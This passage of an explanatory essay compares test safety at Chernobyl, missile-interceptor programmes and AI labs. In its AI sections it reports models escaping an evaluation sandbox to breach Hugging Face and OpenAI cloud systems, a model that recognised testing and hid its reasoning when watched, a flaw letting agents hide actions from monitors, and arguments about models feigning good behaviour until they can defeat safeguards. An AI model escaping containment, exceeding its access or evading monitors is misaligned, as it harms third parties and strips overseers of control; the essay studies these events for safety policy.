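A serious outside review of the test might have brought this up. Soviet rules didn't require the plant to get approval from the designers or the regulator, although the test changed the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protection systems. The official Soviet report of 1986 criticized the plan's safety section as "drafted in a purely formal way", *Nuclear News* reported at the time. The later commission found nothing wrong with the idea of the test, but thought the people who planned it didn't understand how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

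Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International's *How it was* that the test had no influence on the accident. He had his own conduct to defend, but he was right that the emergency cooling made no difference. The commission also noted that the operating rules allowed similar conditions to arise without a test. However, the reactor was due to shut down for maintenance that night, so the staff had little reason other than the test to force its power back up after it collapsed.

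### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws without help. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on models including a research model it used only internally, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that the models obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded source code. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The internal model carried out most of the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its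 own models as responsible five days later.

OpenAI had disabled the safeguards it uses in its products, including the systems that automatically review and block risky actions, to see how far the models could go. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running on these evaluations either. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

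OpenAI had a warning too. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that models in testing had reached the open internet. The company has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a model Meta was developing hacked another party's system because an outside testing company had misconfigured its environment.

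OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused some training. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

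### How far the comparison holds

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | OpenAI evaluation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a slowing turbine could power cooling pumps | Find out how well models could exploit security flaws |
| Protections reduced for the test | Emergency cooling | Automatic review and blocking of risky actions |
| Oversight | The plant's chief engineer approved disconnecting the cooling; no outside approval needed | No misbehaviour monitoring, unlike internal deployments |
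| Earlier warning | Rod fault found in 1983 | Models reached the internet in May |
| Time available to intervene | Under a minute once the test began | More than 30 hours between the escape and the break-in |
| Harm | 31 deaths, about 7,000 injuries, a destroyed reactor | Stolen credentials and source code |

In both cases, people reduced protections to get a clean measurement, and they watched or reviewed the test less strictly than its risks called for. The parallel is limited, because the protection that the planners removed for the measurement at Chernobyl turned out not to matter. The harm there came from a design fault and an improvised change of plan. At OpenAI the missing protections mattered a great deal, because automatic blocking might have stopped the models and monitoring would probably have revealed what they were doing.

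The models also looked for a way around their containment, which a reactor doesn't do. OpenAI had given them hacking assignments and removed the usual restraints, so an attempt to escape was much easier to foresee than the chain of events at Chernobyl.

Lawmakers may again hold tests to a lower standard. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI can escape human control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the draft, a company would probably not have to report a similar incident.

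### What a test plan needs

A test like these needs its own risk assessment, starting from the worst result it could plausibly give. OpenAI's evaluation was safe only if the models were too weak to break out of their environment. But it was measuring their ability to break into things, so the isolation was less reliable the better they performed.

Assessors also have to specify which conditions the assessment covers. Nobody had assessed the Chernobyl turbine test at 200 megawatts. The IAEA's group recommends that, when a plan stops working, staff halt the test and use a process prepared beforehand to judge any change. In AI evaluations, the equivalent of a drop to 200 megawatts might be a stronger model, a new tool or a much longer running time.

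Planners can often limit the damage by using only as much of the real system as the measurement needs. The Chernobyl turbine received no more steam once the valves had closed, so a running reactor added little to the measurement. The plan could have required staff to shut the reactor down at 700 megawatts, with enough control rods in the core, when the turbine began to slow. For a hacking evaluation, the developer can supply invented targets and keep real passwords and outside connections out of the model's reach. Meta's case suggests that these limits must also apply to contractors.

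Someone also needs the authority to stop the test, preferably someone who doesn't need its results. At Chernobyl, the people who wanted to complete the test also decided whether to continue. OpenAI has since made pausing the default. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system called Control Room that can then cut off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds. Individual researchers' code doesn't control it, and if it fails, it refuses all requests. Each job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. These controls are independent of individual researchers, but not of OpenAI itself.

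In OpenAI's replay of the incident, the new monitoring raised an alert after about 30 minutes. With another half hour for the decision and 35 seconds for the cut-off, the company could have stopped the models about an hour after the escape, more than a day before the break-in. This assumes that people follow the rule and that the models haven't already started programs elsewhere that keep running without them.

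The stop also has to work in the state that the test creates. At Chernobyl, pressing the emergency button probably set off the explosion. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 onwards, using the emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If that is right, the last safe moment to press the button came almost an hour before the test began, and a stop rule that applied only during the test would have taken effect too late.

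### Whether protections spoil the measurement

A tester could object that a test with every protection switched on hides what the system can do. The objection is serious, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score zero on a hacking evaluation however capable it is. Refusals similarly hid the difference between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

But the objection applies only to protections that change the behaviour under test, such as refusal training and automatic blocking. Like a filter in shadow deployment, a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't change the score. OpenAI could have kept its monitors on in July and measured the same abilities. At Chernobyl, even if the measurement required the staff to isolate the emergency cooling, they didn't have to do so 11 hours early. Monitoring may still affect a test if the model realises that somebody is watching and behaves differently.

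Isolation is harder to reconcile with realism. Developers can't observe how a model would behave on the internet if it has no connection, and a strong model may recognise a simulated internet as fake. Some measurements will therefore be less accurate. Often that is acceptable, because the developer mainly needs to know whether the model is dangerous enough to require stricter protection. In August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, but it applied its strictest security rules without first testing the model's full capabilities.

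## Missile interceptors fielded before they were tested

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed a case of concurrency in missile defence for more than twenty years. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) defines concurrency as an overlap between developing a technology and developing the product that uses it, or between developing the product and producing it. Chernobyl's Unit 4, which went into service before anyone had shown that its turbine could power the cooling pumps, is another case, as are the reactors that American regulators licensed before LOFT had tested their emergency cooling.

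### The 2004 deadline

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to protect the United States against a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track the warhead and try to distinguish it from decoys and debris. A rocket then carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it destroys the warhead by steering into it at a closing speed of up to 10 kilometres a second. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* reports 44 interceptors as of 2021, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

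In 2002 the president ordered the Department of Defense to field a first version of the missile defense system by 2004. To save time, the department excused its new Missile Defense Agency from the normal procurement process until the agency had a mature system to hand over. The agency put its first interceptor in a silo in 2004, before that configuration had passed a flight test. The first hit came in 2006, on a flight intended only to collect data. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), the Pentagon's chief tester reported that the hit would not have destroyed the warhead.

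The agency's director told Congress in 2011 that the first interceptors were "more akin to prototypes" than to finished products. Engineers had concentrated on making the design work and gave too little attention to whether a factory could build it consistently. They kept changing the design, so the interceptors in the silos differed from one another, and a test of one was weaker evidence about the rest. In 2007 the agency began replacing questionable parts. It found more problems during the work, and by 2012 it expected the repairs to cost between $14 million and $24 million per interceptor. GAO warned that the repairs made by then had not fixed every known fault and did not guarantee reliability.

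### Twelve interceptors with a design fault

In 2004 the agency also committed to producing a second kill vehicle, the CE-II, before it had finished developing the first. The CE-II was meant mainly to replace obsolete parts, but the new parts changed how the vehicle performed, so it needed its own flight tests.

The first attempt to hit a target, in January 2010, failed because someone at the factory had left out a small locking wire. In December the CE-II reached the target and picked out the right object, but missed. Investigators traced this failure to the design of the unit that measures the vehicle's motion. They concluded that ground tests could not reproduce the conditions in space, so more ground tests of the same kind would probably not have exposed the fault.

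By then the agency had accepted 12 of the new interceptors and used two of them in the failed tests. It stopped deliveries but let the contractor keep making parts that the fault didn't affect, and it brought forward repairs to older interceptors to keep the production line busy. GAO had warned that concurrency creates pressure to keep a factory running even after a failed test.

The agency had expected a single flight test, costing $236 million, to confirm that the CE-II worked. By February 2012 the estimate had risen to about $1 billion. The new estimate included the second failed test ($240 million), a flight to check the new design without a target ($141 million), a third attempt at an intercept ($269 million) and the investigations ($91 million).

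GAO uses this increase as an example of the ill effects of concurrency, but most of it probably came from the test failures themselves, since the agency would have had to investigate them and repeat the flights even if it had built only test vehicles. Concurrency added the cost of repairing the ten remaining interceptors, which GAO later put at $186 million, and disrupted production. It also left military commanders with interceptors they couldn't count on. The agency had intended the CE-II to be ready in fiscal year 2009, but in 2012 GAO expected commanders to wait until at least 2013 for enough information to decide whether it was ready.

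### What eight intercept tests can establish

The third attempt with the CE-II succeeded. GAO gives the record from 2007 to 2019 for all three versions of the kill vehicle, each of which the agency produced for operational use before it had hit a target in a test:

| Kill vehicle | Intercept tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| CE-I (first version) | 3 | 2 |
| CE-II | 3 | 1 |
| CE-II Block I | 2 | 2 |
| All | 8 | 5 |

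Five hits in eight tests is a success rate of 63%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, at 95% confidence. This range holds only if the three versions are equally good. The newest version hit in both of its tests, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

Commanders plan to fire several interceptors at each missile. If each had a 63% chance of hitting and their failures were independent, four of them would all miss only about 2% of the time. However, a design fault like the one in December 2010 could make all four miss. The agency didn't test firing two interceptors at one target until March 2019. By 2020 it had not tried an intercept at night or against several missiles at once.

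The agency can't cover every situation with flight tests, because they are very expensive and test ranges have safety limits. It relies on simulations for the rest, but engineers need flight data to check the simulations. By 2012 the agency had collected only 15% of the critical measurements it needed for its models, partly because flights failed or were delayed. The simulations therefore couldn't make up for the missing flight tests.

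### The redesigned vehicle

The next version, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, was supposed to avoid these problems. Chaplain (2020), in *Missile Defense*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the Missile Defense Agency had at first planned to make production decisions after flight tests. In 2017, after North Korea's missiles improved, the agency decided to develop and produce the vehicle at the same time and to run fewer flight tests.

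Two years later the department cancelled the programme, but the fault that ended it was older than the acceleration. To save money, the designers had used commercial parts and components from the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that the United States was developing with Japan. The details are classified, but GAO describes a long series of warnings:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | Specialists at Johns Hopkins University warn the SM-3 contractor about specific performance risks |
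| June 2015 | The agency waives the requirements concerned, because a redesign would cost too much time and money |
| November 2015 | A review of the new kill vehicle rates the same risks as very likely to occur, with major consequences |
| March 2017 | The programme concludes that it can remove nearly all of the risk; an outside reviewer warns that the schedule leaves no time if it can't |
| October 2018 | Tests of the parts point to significant risk |
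| August 2019 | The outside reviewer, by now an Under Secretary of Defense, cancels the programme |

By then the agency had spent $1.21 billion. The estimated cost had risen from $0.87 billion to $2.91 billion, and GAO calculated that raising the initial order from eight vehicles to 20 explained less than 15% of the increase.

This makes the redesigned vehicle a poor example of the harm that concurrency does by itself. The acceleration left less time to correct the design, but people had identified the risk years earlier and didn't need a flight test to find it. The agency could have tested the parts before the March 2017 design review, when changes would have been easier. The CE-II's fault, by contrast, appeared only in flight.

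### The Next Generation Interceptor

The agency applied some of these lessons when it planned the replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor. It planned to test the critical parts before the first major design review. It had proposed to start production after one successful flight without an intercept, but after consulting the Pentagon's testing office it raised the requirement to two successful intercepts.

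GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the agency again planned to overlap design and production, to bring flight tests forward on a schedule that was already optimistic. This may be less risky than what the agency did in 2004. If the early units are only for testing, a fault in them will add expense and delay, but nobody will be relying on them for protection.

The department wanted to field the interceptor in 2028. Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reported that Congress wanted it sooner and that the competing companies thought they could deliver a year early. The schedule has since slipped, and ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Completes NGI Second-Stage Motor Burst Test* (2026) quotes the winning company as aiming for 2030. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) attributes an 18-month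 delay to problems with the motor. Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year* mentions delays from choosing between the competitors early. The existing interceptors are nearing the end of their planned service life, so waiting for the new one is also risky.

Other weapons programmes face similar pressure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the Pentagon's fast track between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they joined. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force has been testing parts of a new hypersonic cruise missile while still completing its design, and would have to redesign any key parts that failed.

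### The department's replies

The department has often agreed with GAO in principle but resisted on timing. In 2012 it accepted six of GAO's seven recommendations and part of the seventh. It agreed not to restart CE-II production until an intercept had succeeded. It also agreed to review all the agency's programmes for concurrency, but only after it had set the dates for fielding them. GAO objected that the review should come first and help to determine the dates. GAO seems right, since the deadline usually creates the overlap.

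In 2012, GAO and the department disagreed about the SM-3 Block IB, a Navy interceptor that had failed its first flight test. GAO wanted the agency to report the cause of the failure before buying more. The department refused to delay purchases because it wanted to keep suppliers in business. The agency later followed related advice from GAO by adding tests and postponing full-rate production, although it continued yearly production in smaller numbers.

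In 2024 the department rejected four of GAO's five recommendations on the Next Generation Interceptor, mostly because it said it was already doing what GAO asked. The recommendations concerned keeping up with changes in enemy missiles and building realistic simulations. GAO now lists all five as implemented. After the report, a senior official ordered the agency to deal with the risks, and the agency roughly tripled the money for developing simulations in its 2027 budget request. But in some cases GAO accepted plans and budget requests as sufficient, so the simulations may still fall short. None of the five recommendations was to stop overlapping design and production.

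### The case for fielding early

GAO concedes that the agency probably could not have met the deadlines it had been given without concurrency. It also accepts that some overlap is sensible, such as ordering slow-to-make materials once most development tests are done.

A partial defence can be valuable if the threat is urgent. An interceptor with a one-in-three chance of hitting an incoming missile would be much better than none, and an attacker couldn't be sure it would fail. The early interceptors may still have been worth fielding even though no such attack has come since 2004, because they were there in case one did.

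People also learn things from fielding a system that they may not learn from a test programme. Crews practised with the real equipment, and technicians found new faults when they took the first interceptors apart for repair. The agency's director defended early purchases of the SM-3 partly on the grounds that they would test the manufacturing process and provide data on reliability and maintenance.

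These arguments are stronger for the five interceptors of the first deployment than for the 12 CE-IIs. GAO reasoned in 2012 that the agency now had an initial defence in place and could develop later versions more carefully.

### A simple cost model

A Pentagon official told Congress around 2012 that the right amount of concurrency depends on how risky the development is, how urgent the need is, and the likely cost if things go wrong. A small model using only invented numbers shows how these three factors combine.

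Suppose an agency can field interceptors now or wait two years for a decisive flight test. The design has a 40% chance of having a serious flaw, and repairing each fielded interceptor would cost $20 million.

expected repair cost = chance of a flaw × units fielded before the test × repair cost per unit

For ten interceptors, this is 0.4 × 10 × $20 million = $80 million.

If the agency waits, the country goes without protection for two years. Suppose that a working defence is worth $100 million a year and a flawed one is worth nothing. The protection lost by waiting then counts only in the 60% of cases where the design is sound:

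cost of delay = 0.6 × 2 years × $100 million a year = $120 million

The agency should therefore field the ten interceptors now. The next table varies the number of interceptors, on the assumption that five are enough for the small attack in question, which keeps the loss from delay the same.

| Units fielded before the test | Expected repair cost | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
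| 5 | $40 million | $120 million | Field now |
| 10 | $80 million | $120 million | Field now |
| 15 | $120 million | $120 million | Equal |
| 30 | $240 million | $120 million | Wait |

The cheapest plan of all is to field five now and hold back the rest until after the test.

The CE-II did turn out to be flawed. In 2012 a programme official expected repairs to cost about $18 million for each of ten interceptors, or $180 million in total, close to the $186 million that GAO later reported. Either figure is less than half the average cost of one interceptor, $421 million including its share of development. Concurrency doesn't look disastrous on repair costs alone, but the model leaves out the disruption to production and the danger of relying on a defence that doesn't work.

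The answer can change completely if a flaw causes harm that nobody can undo. The repair bill then matters much less than the size of that harm and the chance that it happens before the test reveals the flaw. Suppose this chance is 5% and the harm is equivalent to $10 billion:

expected harm = 0.4 × 0.05 × $10 billion = $200 million

Waiting is now better, even if the agency would field only one unit, provided that one failure is enough to cause the harm. But if the chance is 1% instead of 5%, the expected harm falls to $40 million and fielding early is better again. An agency can estimate repair costs from experience, but it may have no good way to tell whether the chance is 1% or 5%.

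A missile that gets past a faulty interceptor would have got through without one too, so the interceptor adds to the harm only if leaders take more risks because they trust it. Similarly, a weak filter on a chatbot that is already in use may do little damage by itself, but a flaw in the filter could do great harm if the developer releases a more dangerous model because of it.

### Interceptors and software

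The interceptors' record is of limited use for judging concurrency in general, because nobody built the same system without concurrency for comparison. The Next Generation Interceptor is running late even though the agency planned more early testing, so a delay alone isn't good evidence against concurrency.

An interceptor can also sit unfired in its silo for its whole working life, so years of operation provide information about storage, maintenance and training but hardly any about whether it would hit a warhead. The programme averaged fewer than one flight test a year, although early plans had allowed for as many as four.

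A filter on a popular chatbot may judge millions of requests a day. Its developer can also replace every copy at once, without anything like the $18 million repair to each interceptor. Fielding before testing is complete therefore costs much less with software than with interceptors when faults are easy to notice and reverse, as false alarms are. But for a catastrophic miss that might happen once in several years, the developer may have little more evidence from operation than the crews in Alaska do.

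## Building AI safeguards while models advance: iteration, pauses and waiting periods

AI developers practise concurrency too, since they design safeguards while the models those safeguards must control are still changing. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, defended a version of this approach in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that AI companies should develop safety practices much as they develop products, releasing an early version and then improving it.

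### Early release and revision

Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power. Reactor regulators quantify a limited set of risks, those that could damage the core and release radioactivity. The list of AI risks is longer and vaguer. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would need to know which steps of production AI can speed up, for which weapons and which people, and by how much. The systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so there are no incidents to study. Good answers may come only after dangerous systems exist, and Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades, as it did in other industries.

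Karnofsky doesn't want to delay AI, or all regulation, until then. He prefers if-then commitments, which he had described three months earlier in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. One of his examples is Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities to test for and the protections that might be necessary if a model has them. The company called the framework exploratory.

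An early commitment will often lack a full explanation or justification, so it is not the kind of analysis a reactor operator produces. Karnofsky suggests that critics ask how often a company revises its commitments, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them. In 2024, he also thought that companies could revise their commitments faster and that more companies could take part.

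The argument for iteration is persuasive for practices whose faults show up quickly and do little damage. Anthropic's filters went from refusing 44% of ordinary traffic to flagging 0.05% in about a year and a half, and prior research could not have replaced that experience. The argument is less persuasive for promises about events that haven't happened, because a company can rewrite its threshold for biological weapons every year without ever learning whether it is in the right place.

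Older industries may also offer more to borrow than Karnofsky's contrast implies. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points to cybersecurity, finance and environmental protection. The reactor regulators of 1973 are another example. Where they had no evidence, they required companies to make unfavourable assumptions, and an AI developer could make such assumptions too without waiting decades.

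If-then commitments have influenced AI developers' decisions since 2024. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI slowed its research in August 2026 for two reasons, one of which was evidence that the Astra model might reach the highest cyber threshold in the company's framework.

A company can also weaken a commitment when revising it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Critics who judged OpenAI only by how often it revises would give it credit for this change. They should also ask whether each revision made the commitment stricter or looser, and what evidence prompted it.

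### The first critical try

Revision works only if people survive the failures they are supposed to learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. At some point they will have to rely on the same methods to control a system that could kill everyone if the methods failed.
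3. The stronger system will have options that the weaker ones lacked, so some problems will appear only then.
4. After a failure at that level, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

The methods therefore have to work on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left. The argument also applies to staged pilots. A pilot isn't the critical try if its system is too weak to defeat the safeguards, and it is already as dangerous as a full release if the system is strong enough to defeat them.

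Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people need to succeed on the first critical try but, unlike Yudkowsky, thought they could learn a lot about alignment beforehand by building small models of the expected failures and using ordinary trial and error on them. He thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions than for science, because a company can build the system without solving alignment and may do so.

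A calculation with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is safe, a 10% chance that it has an ordinary fault that shows up in 1% of trials, and a 10% chance that it will behave well until it is strong enough to defeat its safeguards. The developer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failure. It then examines the model with a detector that recognises 90% of models with hidden intentions and never flags a safe one, and the detector finds nothing.

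| Possibility | Before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | After the detector also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Ordinary fault | 10% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Behaves well until it could win | 10% | 11.1% | 1.2% |

The trials almost eliminate the ordinary fault, but they make the third possibility slightly more likely, because a model of that kind passes every trial. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's point. The detector is the kind of thing Christiano had in mind. Researchers can test it by training small models to hide bad intentions and counting how many it catches.

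In that case, however, the 90% comes from weaker models with deliberately planted faults. If the detector recognises only 10% of real cases in the stronger model, the last figure in the table is about 10% instead of 1.2%, and the inspection has achieved almost nothing. Detectors of hidden intentions have no scaling analysis like the one the AP600's designers used.

Experience in 2026 supports parts of both arguments. The models that broke into Hugging Face misbehaved before they were strong enough to win. The economic damage was still small, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and other developers could learn from the incident. Christiano expected this kind of early failure. His worry about institutions also looks justified, because OpenAI had seen models reach the internet weeks earlier and hadn't acted in time.

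However, test results that show no problems are becoming harder to trust. According to Rodriguez, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model after the outside testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

Yudkowsky is right that no pilot can test the last step in advance, but his argument doesn't establish how likely that step is to fail. That depends on how many informative failures come first and whether people have time to act on them. Fast progress reduces that time. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they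 be?* (2026), which quotes him, describes a forecast of an overthrow that soon as an outlier. Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, as thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. This fits his 2022 reply, since learning from small failures takes time.

### Holding back the model while the safeguards catch up

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began waiting after building a model before taking the next risky step with it.

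| Measure | What it holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
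| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | Its use for alignment, security and other safety work |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, for 60 to 90 days at first, at every frontier company | Safety work |

OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen the environments where it trains and tests models, test their defenses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, among other changes, the company isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut back permissions that had been left on permanently, and removed shared services that might have weaknesses. Many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to the new environments, and it moved safety research first.

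The company also kept its largest run on hold while it trained smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This tests the whole training process on a small scale. Before the expensive run begins, a smaller one can reveal a broken monitor or a reward that teaches the model to cheat. A smaller run that goes well is harder to interpret, because the large run should produce a more capable model, which may escape an environment that contained the smaller one.

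In September, a network error let a model reach the internet. Either the August work missed the error or somebody introduced it later. During its second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its containment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

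One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its maintainers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. An attacker could have used the flaw against popular web software as well as OpenAI, so the search also helped people outside the company.

Eleven days were enough for this because containment can be tested quickly. Engineers can see whether an agent escaped, fix the hole it used and test it again the same day. Alignment takes much longer to test. During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines saying that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documentation can record that agents failed to escape, but it will provide much less information about what the model would do if it could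 escape.

OpenAI says it has also withheld finished models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. It accepts that its new requirements slow releases.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the file of numbers someone would need to steal to run it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

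The next model can't be studied during these weeks because it doesn't exist yet, so the time is for work on everything around it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number gives an idea of how much needed fixing, but not of how much remains. Testing whether a skilled team could still steal the model weights would be a better measure.

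Doing the security work first makes sense even if the delay is short. A company can patch a filter after release but can't recover stolen weights. In the cost model for interceptors, waiting was the better choice because of this kind of irreversible harm.

Alignment research needs longer than six weeks. In his September essay, Amodei explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

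### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei's waiting periods are meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human involvement or understanding. Under Anthropic's own rule, a new frontier model can't contribute to capabilities research for its first 14 days. The proposed law would make every frontier company wait an initial 60 to 90 days whenever a model was significantly more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the period.

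During the wait, the company's safety researchers can use the model for real work under monitoring. The wait is then something like the first stage of a pilot, with the most sensitive use held back. Two weeks is long enough to run automated tests, replay old sessions and find common misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, though, 14 days without a serious incident is compatible with a true rate as high as one every five days or so. Ninety days without one would lower that limit to about one a month. Counting tasks instead of days gives many more trials, but helps only with failures that a monitor detects at once.

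People also need time to investigate. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic working on a study of the company's research speed, which METR published in November. An investigation that long would fit within the longer version of the proposed legal waiting period but not within 14 days.

The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a capable model can find flaws that people miss. But it also lets a model that nobody has fully examined help build tests and monitors for itself and its successors. If the model were misaligned, this would be one of the worst first uses for it. Separate checks on its safety work, by people or by older models with a longer record, would reduce that risk.

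The law would also need a good definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could build a much stronger model through a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the waiting period.

Amodei and OpenAI both want a second kind of rule, which would allow progress past certain capability levels only if safeguards improve. This would in effect make the if-then commitment a shared obligation. Karnofsky had hoped for something similar. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that a company can prototype policies for regulators to impose. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). At the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes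 para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values for his thresholds and that he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Checking a pause from outside

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The piece also points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale in October.

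The prospectus is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. A false statement in it carries legal risk, so the writer believes the company did postpone something. The prospectus is much weaker evidence about what the company did with the time.

The 14-day rule raises a different difficulty, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. Better training data for a coding model, for example, might make it both more capable and less likely to cheat. An assessor with records of which jobs used the new model could check the dates fairly easily, but would still have to judge what each job was for.

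Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff such access. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November study as commercially sensitive, and that the company decides what access evaluators get. thezvi, who supports the idea, thinks evaluators are already getting less than the employee-like access that was promised. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would stop a company that wanted to follow the letter of the law and ignore its purpose.

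In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified this. Patches would be a good place for outside verification to begin, because they are much easier to check than a company's schedule.

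### Rivals who keep going

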